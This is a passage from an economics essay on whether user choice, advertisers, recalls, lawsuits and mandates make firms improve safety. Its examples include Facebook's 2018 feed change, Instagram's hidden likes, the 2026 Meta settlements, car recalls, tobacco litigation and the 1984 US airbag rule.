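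Allcott and colleagues put both results into a model and estimated that self-control problems account for 31 percent of the use of these apps. If that share held for a single platform, and the platform eliminated its users' self-control problems, it would need 45 percent more users to keep its revenue. The 31 percent estimate is uncertain because the participants were volunteers, the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, and the model relies on assumptions about how habits fade.

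### Why unhappy users stay

A person who dislikes what a platform does to her can leave, but she can't make everyone else leave too. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured how much this matters in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked students how much payment they would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks. Active TikTok users wanted $55 on average, and Instagram users $47. Economists would usually conclude from this that both products made their users better off.

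The researchers then asked about a deactivation that covered all participating students at the university, including the respondent, and said they would carry it out if two-thirds of the university signed up. For this, the average TikTok user was willing to *pay* $24 and the average Instagram user $6.

| Average for active users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to deactivate alone | $55 | $47 |
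| Payment needed to deactivate if other participants already had | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone, themselves included, to deactivate | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to deactivate | 60% | 46% |

Many students apparently used the platforms because everyone else did, and the most common reason they gave was fear of missing out. When the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, students wanted those apps to keep existing, so the result doesn't just reflect a general dislike of technology. But only about half of the students who started the surveys agreed to join the deactivation study, and those who refused may have been more attached to their apps.

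Customers' main threat to a company is that they will leave, and that threat is weaker for social media than for cars. A driver who no longer trusts his car can buy another make and lose nothing by being the first to switch. A student who quits Instagram loses touch with friends who are still there, and a healthier rival can't offer her much until they move too. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a platform can even gain by making life worse for people who don't use it.

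### Facebook's 2018 feed change

Facebook made the best-known attempt to improve users' wellbeing even if they spent less time on the site. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour posts from friends and family over videos and articles from publishers, because research suggested that passive viewing was worse for people. He said he expected time on Facebook to fall. At the end of the month, Facebook (2018) reported that earlier changes, such as showing fewer viral videos, had cut use by about 50 million hours a day. This was about 5 percent of total time on the site, according to BBC's *Facebook users spending less time online*, or roughly two minutes a day for each daily user.

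Revenue in the same quarter was 47 percent higher than a year earlier. Daily users rose from 1.37 billion to 1.40 billion over the quarter, too small an increase to make up for the lost time by itself. But the average price per ad increased by 43 percent, according to Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage*. Zuckerberg argued that time spent interacting with other people earned more than passive viewing, WGBH (2018) reported. He may have been right, but the figures can't establish that the change paid for itself, only that the company could afford it, because advertisers were moving their budgets to Facebook anyway.

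Internal documents later revealed a second motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. A training video gave both reasons for the change: an ethical duty to users and the risk that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them". So at least some people inside Facebook believed that harming users' wellbeing would lower retention, the share of users who still use a service after a given time.

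To carry out the change, Facebook scored each post by the interactions it produced. A like was worth one point, a reaction or a reshare without text five, and a substantial comment or message thirty. Tests in August 2018 found that time spent had fallen, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved, so the change had succeeded by the company's commercial measures.

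The change worked less well for users. Publishers and political parties began to write more angry posts, because those attract long comments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to raise its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 percent. When Facebook surveyed its users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse. Facebook had raised its count of "meaningful" interactions without making them more meaningful, so only the measurement had improved, as with the tar ratings of light cigarettes. The surveys also suggest that retention is an unreliable measure of wellbeing, since more people were returning each day to a feed that many thought had got worse.

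To fix the problem, Facebook's data scientists proposed that the company stop boosting posts that its software predicted long chains of people would reshare. The company made this change for political and health information in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but would not launch it if it seriously reduced the interactions score. In 2021 Facebook began expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

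The company defended the original change. In Fox Business's *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson said that research showed interacting with friends and family was better for people's wellbeing than the alternative, and that partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. A vice president told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any ranking system, and that Facebook had a team working to limit the damage.

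### Hidden likes and break reminders

In April 2019, Instagram, which Facebook owns, began testing a smaller change that hid a post's like count from everyone except the person who posted it. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said he wanted to take some pressure off young people.

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked the documents that made the results public. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a Harvard discussion paper based on those documents, reports that hiding likes reduced Instagram's revenue by 1.0 percent (±0.9). People saw about as many ads as before but clicked on 0.9 percent fewer. Users who tried the feature cared less about likes and reported "positive impacts on themselves, and on others", though some missed using the counts to judge which posts were worth reading.

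Instagram's revenue in 2019 was about $20 billion, according to press reports at the time, so a 1 percent loss would be $200 million a year. The true loss could plausibly be between $20 million and $380 million. Almost all of c, the cost of the change, was therefore lost revenue.

The company's researchers tentatively recommended launching the feature on Instagram in March 2020, mainly because policymakers, journalists and academics liked it. They called the decision "a judgment call" because the research did not strongly support it. A later document discussed blocking the launch because the feature missed commercial targets, including revenue. Instagram released it in May 2021, as an option that users had to turn on.

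Mosseri gave a different explanation. According to Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*, he said that hiding likes had affected people's feelings and their use of Instagram much less than the company had expected, and that users were divided about it. The two accounts can be reconciled. A loss of 1 percent is a small effect on use but a lot of money, and the evidence of benefit was mostly self-reported. With c fairly certain and d in doubt, a company that cared only about profit would not have hidden likes by default, and one that cared somewhat about its teenage users might also have hesitated.

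Making a safety feature optional can leave it almost unused. In August 2026 George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified about Instagram's "Take a Break" reminder in a trial over harm to young users. The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default* reports his testimony that about two in every 1,000 teenage users had adopted it. He said that someone had proposed turning it on for everyone, and that the company refused because it expected this to lower its main measures of use. Meta's lawyer replied that two in 1,000 still meant hundreds of thousands of teenagers, and Volichenko agreed that the company's public statements about the tool had been accurate. Meta has since turned the reminder on by default for under-18s.

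Teenagers may have wanted the reminder despite these figures. Seventy-eight percent of the adults in Allcott and colleagues' experiment used time limits, but a survey had walked them through choosing one, and all had volunteered for a study of their phone use. Instagram's users had to find a setting themselves. Another former Meta employee, Arturo Béjar, compared this to having to switch on an airbag every time you get into a car. GM's optional airbags had a similar problem.

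Companies also decide how much to find out about the harm their products do. In 2020 Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study of people who stopped using Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to court filings described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The filings allege that Meta then called off further work. Meta has said that it stopped because the method was flawed, and that its research shows no clear link between teenagers' social media use and poor wellbeing. The objection to the method has some merit, because people who know they have given up Facebook may well expect to feel better, which could affect their answers. Meta could have addressed this with a better study, but it had little commercial reason to run one.

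### Whether restraint pays in the long run

Companies usually decide on a change by giving it to a random sample of users for a few weeks and comparing their use with everyone else's. This method undervalues changes that work by keeping people from leaving. Suppose a platform loses 10 percent of its users each year and replaces them with new ones. A healthier design cuts time per user by 5 percent but lowers the yearly loss to 9.5 percent. The number of users will eventually rise by 5.3 percent, exactly enough to restore revenue, but it will be only 0.5 percent higher after one year and about 2 percent higher after five. A one-month test would show the full drop in time per user and almost none of the growth in users.

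In 2022, Facebook analysts reported on an experiment in which they sent some users far fewer notifications, keeping only those that seemed most useful. These users visited less often at first, but over about a year the loss turned into a gain, and they were also more satisfied. If Facebook had stopped the experiment after a few weeks, it would have concluded that the extra notifications were good for business.

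YouTube has built a similar idea into its ranking. It asks some viewers to give videos they watched one to five stars, and counts watch time as valuable only if the video gets four or five. It trains its software to predict those ratings for everyone else. The company says this helps keep viewers over the long run, but it has published little that would let outsiders check.

Pinterest, where people collect pictures of things such as recipes and furniture, has made wellbeing part of its public strategy. Bill Ready, its chief executive since 2022, says the company gives more weight to what people deliberately save than to how long they look at something. Pinterest grew from 433 million monthly users in mid-2022 to 553 million at the end of 2024, but it also improved its shopping features over that period. Many of its users come to plan a purchase, which makes a short visit unusually valuable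 to advertisers, so a video app that copied the strategy might do much worse.

These examples seem to be good evidence that companies which look only at short tests will sometimes harm both their users and themselves, but weaker evidence that the market rewards wellbeing in general. Facebook sent fewer notifications and ended up with more use, so the interests of the company and its users happened to coincide. None of the examples covers a change that benefits users by permanently reducing their time on the service, which is what many participants in *Digital Addiction* wanted. Companies are also more likely to publish experiments that turned out well.

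### Advertisers as the paying customers

Advertisers can punish a platform more directly than its users can, because they provide its revenue. Their interests only partly overlap with users' interests. A soap company doesn't want its ad next to a racist post, but it has no reason to object when a teenager scrolls until two in the morning, since the teenager sees more of its ads.

In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies, including Unilever and Coca-Cola, joined an advertising boycott of Facebook organised by civil rights groups over hate speech. It had little effect on revenue. Facebook said its advertising revenue grew about 10 percent year on year in the first three weeks of July, about the same rate as in the previous quarter. Its total revenue in the third quarter was 22 percent higher than a year before. Facebook had more than nine million advertisers, most of them small businesses that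 depended on it to find customers. When a large brand withdrew, others could buy the space in the auctions that set Facebook's prices.

The boycott may have had more influence on policy. On the day Unilever announced its withdrawal, Zuckerberg said that Facebook would ban a wider range of hateful ads and label posts that broke its rules but were left up as newsworthy. In September Facebook, YouTube and Twitter agreed with advertisers on common definitions of harmful content. But Zuckerberg reportedly told his staff that he would not change policy because of a threat to a small part of Facebook's revenue. Politicians and Facebook's own employees were also pressing the company that summer, so it is hard to say how much of the change the advertisers caused.

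Twitter was more exposed because it depended much more on large brands. Many of them left after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, laid off much of its staff and loosened its moderation. In July 2023, Musk said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that the average price of a thousand ad views on Twitter fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. They take this as a hint that advertisers' aversion to toxic content is weak or short-lived. But the higher price does not mean that revenue recovered, because the platform may have been selling fewer ads.

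Losing money did not persuade Musk to restore the old moderation policies. X gave advertisers tools to keep their ads away from particular kinds of post, which protected the brands without changing what users saw. When more companies withdrew in November 2023, after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post, he told them publicly and obscenely to go away. Musk controlled the company and had no public shareholders, so he could accept losses that would have got most chief executives fired. In August 2024 X sued an advertisers' association and several of its members, alleging an illegal boycott, and the association closed the programme through which advertisers had agreed common standards.

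## Recalls, lost reputation and lawsuits

Advertisers left Twitter when the news about it turned bad. Car buyers and investors may also turn against a carmaker that admits to a dangerous defect, and people injured by a product can sue its maker. These punishments come too late for the first victims, but a company that expects them has a reason to make its product safer from the start. That reason is stronger when the company would lose more or thinks the loss is more likely.

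### What a recall costs a carmaker

In a recall, a carmaker tells owners about a safety defect and repairs it for free. It may also lose sales, face lawsuits and damage its reputation. Economists estimate these further costs with an event study, which measures how the company's share price moves when the news comes out. Garber and Adams (1998), in *Product and Stock Market Responses to Automotive Product Liability Verdicts*, use a standard version. They use the 120 trading days before the news to estimate how the shares usually move with the market, then predict the shares' return over the next two days. The abnormal return is the difference between the actual return and this prediction.

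Suppose the shares of a carmaker worth $50 billion usually move 1.2 percent when the market moves 1 percent. On the day of a recall the market rises 0.5 percent, so the shares should rise 0.6 percent. If they fall 1 percent, the difference, called the abnormal return, is -1.6 percent, or a loss of $800 million. If the repairs will cost $100 million, investors apparently expect the recall to cost the company $700 million in other ways. This reasoning fails if investors already knew about the defect, or if other important news about the company came out at the same time.

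In 1985, George Jarrell and Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of how much recalls cost shareholders, using car recalls from 1975 to 1981. They found that a carmaker's shareholders lost about twelve times the direct cost of a recall, and that rivals' shareholders lost money too. Rivals' shares should have risen if recalls mainly brought them customers. Investors may have feared that other makers' cars had similar defects, or that regulators would become stricter with the whole industry.

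In 1988, George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the same recalls. They corrected how some recalls had been classified and tried to exclude periods when other news could have affected share prices. With these changes, they found little evidence that recalls hurt shareholders of either the recalling company or its rivals.

The disagreement affects later work. Jovanovic (2021), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, estimates that reputation makes up 8.3 percent of a firm's value and that welfare is 26 percent of what an ideal policy would achieve. He proposes taxing recalls and paying firms a steady subsidy. But he fitted his model to Jarrell and Peltzman's twelvefold figure, so if that figure is too high, he probably overestimates how much reputation firms stand to lose.

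Even a large loss may not deter a company that doubts anyone will discover the defect. A one-in-ten chance of losing $200 million justifies spending at most $20 million on prevention. In *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, Bromiley and Marcus (1989) question the view that share-price losses after car recalls make further regulation unnecessary.

Studies of sales also suggest a modest penalty. Crafton, Hoffer and Reilly found in 1981 that recalls for severe defects reduced sales of the recalled model, but only briefly. The effect on prices is harder to determine. Uri (1989), in *Analyzing the Impact of Recalls on the Market Valuation of New Cars*, found it difficult, if not impossible, to separate the effect of recalls from other differences in quality between models.

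Toyota's recalls of 2009 and 2010 were a much larger test. The company recalled about 8 million vehicles because their accelerator pedals could stick or get trapped by floor mats, causing uncontrolled acceleration, and it briefly stopped selling eight models in the United States. Its shares lost about a fifth of their value in two weeks. US sales were 16 percent lower in January 2010 than a year earlier and 9 percent lower in February. In March, when Toyota offered interest-free loans, sales were 41 percent higher than a year earlier.

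In 2010, Toyota's US sales were flat while the market grew by 11 percent, so Toyota's market share fell from 17.0 to 15.2 percent. Ford and Hyundai both grew faster than the market, so in this case some rivals seem to have gained. Toyota's share fell further in 2011, but an earthquake in Japan disrupted its production that year. The economist Robert Hammond found little sign of a lasting fall in the resale prices of Toyotas.

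A carmaker can also lose sales over a defect its cars do not have. In 1986 a television programme reported that the Audi 5000 accelerated without warning. Audi's US sales fell from about 74,000 in 1985 to about 12,000 in 1991, although the federal regulator concluded in 1989 that most of the drivers involved had probably pressed the wrong pedal. A real defect did much less harm to GM's sales. In 2014 GM began recalling cars with an ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags. Some of its staff had known of problems with the switch for about a decade, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. GM's US sales still rose about 5 percent in 2014, only slightly less than the industry's. GM no longer sold most of the affected models, so a buyer could reasonably think its new cars were safe.

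Some evidence suggests that carmakers improve after a recall. *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents* (Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert) studied 27 makes of car from 1995 to 2011 and found that larger recalls led to fewer later injuries and recalls, partly because the cars became more reliable. However, an unusually bad year is often followed by a better one anyway. A recall also forces a carmaker to investigate the fault, so the carmaker may learn from the recall even if customers do not punish it.

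### When damages are large enough to matter

Unlike reputation, the threat of a lawsuit doesn't depend on whether future buyers hear about the defect. In the earlier model, L is the legal cost a firm avoids, per unit sold, by making its product safer. If the harm is death, it is roughly

L = d × q × D,

where d is the fall in risk, q is the share of deaths for which the firm pays, and D is the average amount it pays, including legal fees. Take again the $300 device that cuts the risk of death by 1 in 10,000, and suppose that buyers will pay only $200 for it. If D is $5 million, the firm must expect to pay for at least one death in five before the device is worth fitting (0.0001 × 0.2 × $5 million = $100).

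When harm develops slowly, the firm gives less weight to the damages it would pay. If it discounts future costs at 7 percent a year, $100 in damages due in 25 years is worth about $18 when it designs the product. The managers who chose the design may also have retired by the time the damages are due. Harm spread over many people often leads to no lawsuit, because people who have lost $50 each won't sue unless they can join a group action.

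Companies can avoid paying for harm that is hard to trace, even when scientists agree that it happened. A plaintiff usually has to show that the product more likely than not caused his illness. If a product raises its users' risk of an illness by half, it causes one in three of the cases among them. Each user's illness probably had another cause, so every user might lose in court, and the company might pay nothing for the third of cases it caused.

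A company also can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company's owners can expect to lose only $10 million, so they have too little reason to prevent the harm.

Lawsuits could also hurt carmakers by putting off buyers, but Garber and Adams found little sign of this. They collected 93 verdicts against carmakers from 1985 to 1996. In the 61 cases where they could forecast sales, sales of the model involved averaged 1 to 2 percent below forecast in the month after the verdict. Share prices didn't fall on average after the 64 verdicts against American makers. These averages are imprecise, and the sales figures are compatible with anything from an 8 percent fall to a small rise. Few buyers may have heard about the verdicts, since television news rarely covered them.

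A verdict can still cost a company a great deal by affecting other cases. Garber and Adams note that a carmaker may face dozens of suits over the same alleged defect, and that the results of five or ten trials can strongly influence how much it pays to settle the rest. A large award can also lead other injured people to sue.

Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), argue that liability often costs more than it is worth for widely sold products. They think customers and regulators already push the makers of these products towards safety, and insurance already compensates many victims. They estimate that for each dollar a victim receives through liability, about another dollar goes to legal and administrative costs. The few statistical studies they found, on cars, small aircraft and a childhood vaccine, gave little sign that liability had improved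 safety.

In reply, John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky argued that studies of three products could not support such a broad conclusion. They pointed out that regulators miss dangers, that lawsuits uncover information which buyers and regulators then use, and that many victims have poor insurance. They also believe that an injured person is entitled to hold a wrongdoer to account, a benefit that Polinsky and Shavell's calculation omits.

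The two sides disagree less about products whose dangers are hidden. Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability is more useful where buyers and regulators put little pressure on a firm, so their argument against it is stronger for modern cars, with crash ratings and federal rules, than for cigarettes in the 1950s or social media in the 2010s. Goldberg and Zipursky seem right that lawsuits can reveal what a company knew, and that this matters most when nobody else can find out.

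### The Ford Pinto

The Ford Pinto is the usual example of a company deciding that it was cheaper to let people die. Ford introduced this small car for the 1971 model year with the fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a crash from behind could rupture it. In 1977 the magazine Mother Jones published a Ford memo on the costs and benefits of preventing fuel leaks. Ford estimated that prevention would cost $11 per vehicle, or about $137 million for 12.5 million vehicles, and that the benefit would be $49.5 million, mostly from avoiding 180 deaths valued at $200,000 each.

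The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in 1991 that the popular account of this memo is inaccurate. Ford engineers prepared it for the federal regulator in response to a proposed rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. The 12.5 million vehicles were a year's sales for the whole industry, not just Pintos. The $200,000 was the regulator's figure for the cost of a death to society, not Ford's estimate of what it would pay in court.

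The magazine had also claimed that at least 500 people had burned to death in Pintos, but the regulator knew of 27 deaths in Pinto fires after rear-end crashes. Schwartz found that the car's overall death rate was about average for a small car, though its record in rear-end fires was worse than average.

These corrections do not clear Ford. Richard Grimshaw, who was badly burned in a Pinto when he was 13, sued the company in California. The evidence showed that fuel systems had failed in Ford's own crash tests and that several improvements would have cost only a few dollars per car. In 1978 the jury awarded him about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge reduced the punitive damages to $3.5 million. A few months after the verdict, Ford recalled 1.5 million Pintos and similar cars as the regulator was preparing to order a recall.

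The memo's result also depended heavily on the value it gave to a life. The $10 million used in the earlier examples is about $1.4 million in 1973 prices. At that value, preventing 180 deaths would have been worth about $250 million, nearly twice the cost of the changes. A company that honestly followed the regulator's method could therefore have rejected a safety measure that many people would have been willing to pay for.

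It is unclear how much the lawsuits hurt Ford's sales. Garber and Adams cite one researcher who doubted that liability was the main reason Pinto sales fell, though he mentioned speculation that the controversy had hurt sales of other Fords. Fear of losing its reputation can lead a company to hide defects as well as prevent them. In early 1981, Ford stopped announcing recalls to the press and told only the owners, hoping to avoid the kind of coverage the Pinto had received, according to Multinational Monitor's *Ford Recalls Recalls* (1981). It resumed public notices that July because criticism of its silence also threatened sales.

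### Tobacco companies in court

Smokers filed about 800 claims against American cigarette companies between 1954 and 1994. They won at trial only twice, and higher courts overturned both verdicts. The companies argued that smokers had chosen a risk they knew about, and spent so heavily on their defence that many plaintiffs gave up. The statistics linking smoking to disease were not the main obstacle. If smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 20, it causes about 95 percent of lung cancers among smokers, far more than the law requires.

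In 1994 Mississippi became the first state to sue tobacco companies for the cost of treating sick smokers who relied on public health insurance. The argument that smokers had chosen to smoke was harder to use against a state, which could also afford a long case. Leaked documents also began to show what the companies had known. Four states settled separately, and in November 1998 the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement, under which the companies would pay about $206 billion over 25 years.

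Smokers paid much of the settlement. The largest companies immediately raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack, and American cigarette consumption fell by roughly 6 percent in 1999. The settlement probably improved public health mainly by making cigarettes more expensive, much as a tax would. But the payments depend on how many cigarettes a company sells, so a company that sold a safer cigarette would owe just as much per pack, and the settlement added nothing to L.

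The settlement also protected the companies that signed it. If they lost market share to manufacturers that had not joined, their payments to a state could fall, unless the state made those manufacturers set money aside for future claims. This gave the states a financial reason to stop other manufacturers from undercutting the companies the states had sued.

Disclosure may have been the more lasting benefit. The companies had to publish millions of pages of internal documents, which researchers have used to study filters and light cigarettes. The companies also had to close three organisations that had spread doubt about the dangers of smoking.

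The federal government sued cigarette companies separately in 1999. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the main companies had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public for decades about disease, addiction, light cigarettes and second-hand smoke. The government had sought $280 billion in past profits, but an appeals court had ruled that racketeering law allowed only measures to prevent future violations. Kessler banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections. The companies' appeals delayed the first corrections until November 2017.

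These cases changed how the companies behaved without making cigarettes a bad business. Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor, calculated that from 1957 to 2003 Philip Morris gave shareholders the highest return of any surviving company in the original S&P 500 index, nearly 20 percent a year. The return was so high partly because fear of lawsuits kept the share price low, so investors who reinvested their dividends could buy more shares.

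### The social media trials

Two juries ruled against Meta on consecutive days in March 2026, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). A New Mexico jury found that Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about adults sexually exploiting children on Facebook and Instagram. The jury set civil penalties of $375 million. In Los Angeles, a jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harm to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

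The woman's lawyers focused on features such as autoplay because Section 230, a 1996 law, protects companies from liability for what their users post. The trial judge denied both companies a new trial in June, and both appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). TikTok and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, had settled with her before the trial.

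The $6 million award is about what Meta took in every 16 minutes in 2025. But thousands of people have filed similar suits, and if 2,000 of them each won that much, the total would be $12 billion. As with car defects, the companies have more to fear from what an award implies for other cases than from the award itself.

In August the New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, added $567 million and ordered changes to Facebook and Instagram (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). He compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm they cause children to pollution. The order limits users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and requires warnings on the platforms. It covers only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline. Meta said it would appeal.

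Later that month, Meta settled with 47 other states, the District of Columbia and three territories, about a week into a federal trial in California. The company will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years and admits no wrongdoing. Texas made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion. Meta had said in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought this unlikely, if not impossible (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

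Meta's settlement will limit users under 18 to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts these restrictions. Meta must also offer them a feed that is not personalised and block notifications during school hours (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). Most of the obligations last ten years, and an independent auditor will check compliance (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026).

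Meta must also hide like counts from users under 18. Instagram had made this an optional setting in 2021, after its own tests suggested that hiding likes would cost it about 1 percent of its revenue. Legal pressure therefore led to a change that users and advertisers had given the company little reason to make. James Steyer, head of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, said the settlement proved that "the prospect of paying real money works" (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

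Even the full $17.1 billion is a small burden for Meta, since it comes to $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 percent of the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Like the cigarette companies' payments, Meta's payments won't shrink if the product becomes safer, so any continuing pressure to improve safety has to come from the new rules, the auditor and further lawsuits. The rules may be easier to win in a settlement than in court. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports concerns that some of them would have been unconstitutional if a law or a judge had imposed them.

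The states receive about $5.3 billion of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and together pay the same amount. Meta's own daily limit would then fall to one hour. Meta argues that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another", which fits the browser experiment described earlier, in which people who saw less toxic content spent more time on other sites. But the arrangement also gives the states a financial reason to impose the rules Meta negotiated on its competitors. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials in this way, although the tobacco settlement had given states a related incentive.

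YouTube declined to join Meta's settlement, saying it had already invested heavily in protecting young users (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube refuses to join Meta settlement on teen harms*). TikTok settled with Alabama in September on terms similar to Meta's. It will pay the state $116.2 million, and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle.

Meta's deal does not stop individuals or school districts from suing. Meta settled with a plaintiff during jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial. Snap's settlement on 2 November then ended the case (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). The first Los Angeles verdict therefore remains an important guide to what the other suits are worth. If the appeals court decides that Section 230 protects features such as autoplay, the companies will have much less reason to settle the remaining suits.

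## Mandates, taxes and age limits

A mandate is a law or rule that requires a safety feature or forbids a practice. Unlike a settlement such as Meta's, which binds one company after the harm has happened, a mandate binds every company in advance, so no maker has to worry that a rival will save money by leaving the feature out. But products often get safer without mandates. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) reports that the US rate of car deaths fell by about 3 percent a year on average from 1920 to 2010, and Congress did not set up federal car safety standards until 1966. A mandate therefore deserves credit only for improvements that buyers and makers would not have brought about without it, or would have brought about later.

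### The airbag rule of 1984

In July 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the US Secretary of Transportation, issued a rule requiring new cars to protect people in the front seats automatically. Makers had to equip 10 percent of their cars in the 1987 model year, 25 percent in 1988, 40 percent in 1989, and all of them from 1990. They could use airbags, seat belts that fastened themselves, or a padded interior. Automatic belts were the cheapest choice, but owners could easily disconnect many of them, and Albaum reports that Dole wanted airbags on the road. During the phase-in, a car with a driver's airbag and automatic protection for the front passenger therefore counted as one and a half cars toward these quotas.

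The rule would lapse if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the population had passed seat-belt laws that met federal criteria. Carmakers campaigned for belt laws, hoping to escape the rule. Insurers and safety groups also campaigned for them, but tried to make sure that each law failed at least one of the criteria, such as a minimum fine of $25. Most of the laws fell short, so the country ended up with both the belt laws and the rule. Belt use was 12.5 percent before the rule, 42 percent in a 1987 survey of 19 cities, and 79 percent in 2003.

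Passenger airbags were harder to design than driver's airbags. In 1986 Ford told the federal regulator, NHTSA, that it could not solve the remaining problems by the 1990 deadline, and asked permission to fit a driver's airbag and give the passenger an ordinary belt. NHTSA agreed in March 1987, for cars built before September 1993. A maker could now comply with one airbag per car, and in May 1988 Chrysler announced that it would make driver's airbags standard. The insurer USAA offered its customers $300 for buying a car with an optional airbag, and took 60 percent off part of their premium.

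In March 1990 two Chrysler LeBarons with airbags collided head-on in Culpeper, Virginia. Both drivers walked away, though only one had worn a seat belt, and Chrysler boasted about the crash in a large television campaign. Helen Petrauskas, a senior Ford executive, thought news stories like this did more to create demand for airbags than any company's marketing.

Carmakers sold a little over 500,000 cars with driver's airbags in the 1989 model year and more than 2.3 million, or 27 percent of new cars, in the 1990 model year. In late 1991 Congress required airbags for both front seats in every new car from the 1998 model year. By 1995, well ahead of that deadline, almost all new cars had at least one airbag and 90 percent had two.

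In the earlier model's terms, *a* had risen sharply while *d* had hardly changed. Too few cars with airbags had crashed to provide good statistics, so buyers were not responding to them. Insurance data from 1988 had shown no real difference in injury costs.

### Buyers or regulators

Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, concluded that the market for airbags had generally worked efficiently. They estimated that the average buyer would pay $331 for a driver's airbag in 1991, $393 in 1992, $505 in 1993 and $512 in 1994, as people heard about airbags from the media and friends. In their view, makers offered airbags because buyers would pay for them, which cast doubt on the value of car safety regulation.

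Even the 1991 figure is higher than the $258 that federal engineers had estimated for a Ford Tempo's airbag in mass production. The used-car study described earlier found that the price of an airbag fell over these years, but the average buyer could still have come to value airbags more, because buyers who valued them less had begun to set the price.

Albaum replies that Mannering and Winston ignore what happened in the 1980s. At the start of that decade, every maker planned to meet an earlier version of the rule mostly with automatic belts, and he thinks airbags would probably have disappeared without government support. Raymond Peck, the head of NHTSA, scrapped that version in 1981, but he used persuasion and federal contracts to keep the airbag suppliers in business. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Peck had scrapped the rule without good reason. That ruling led to Dole's version.

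Albaum has a stake in this argument, as he acknowledges. He was on the IIHS board when it voted to support Ford's request in 1986, and he had been an officer of an insurance company that campaigned for airbags. But people with the opposite interest gave a similar account. Everyone Abeles and colleagues interviewed in the car industry said regulation was the main reason airbags spread and demand came second.

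Patent counts also support Albaum. Abeles and colleagues counted 871 US airbag patents from before 1980, only 270 from the 1980s, and 1,393 from 1990 to 1994. Inventors seem to have lost interest while the rule was in doubt and returned once it was secure, though growing sales would also have attracted them.

The rule may also have raised the amounts that Mannering and Winston measured. From the 1990 model year, a new car without an airbag usually had automatic belts, which many drivers disliked. Some buyers may have paid for an airbag to avoid these belts, which they could have avoided at no extra cost without the rule.

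Anti-lock brakes, which were not required, give some idea of how far airbags might have spread without a mandate. By 2001, the big American makers fitted anti-lock brakes to fewer than 70 percent of their cars and Japanese makers to about half. GM stopped making them standard on most of its vehicles from the 2003 model year, when each system cost the company about $160. Airbags might have spread further, because anti-lock brakes were generally more expensive and researchers doubted that they prevented many crashes in practice.

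Europe is a closer comparison because it had no airbag mandate. Mercedes had tried to sell airbags there in the early 1980s with little success. Interest grew from about 1990, when car magazines reported that airbags could save people who already wore belts. In 1995 observers expected 40 to 50 percent of new European cars to have a driver's airbag, while almost all new American cars already had one. Demand was low in Italy, Spain and much of France.

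Mannering and Winston are probably right that most American buyers in the early 1990s would have paid for an airbag. But their estimates begin in 1991, after the rule had given makers a reason to build airbags in large numbers. Large-scale production lowered the cost, and crashes involving those airbags convinced buyers of their value. The rule seems to have mattered most before many buyers wanted airbags. The 1991 law probably mattered more for vehicles whose makers were slower to respond, such as light trucks, only 18 percent of which had passenger airbags in 1995.

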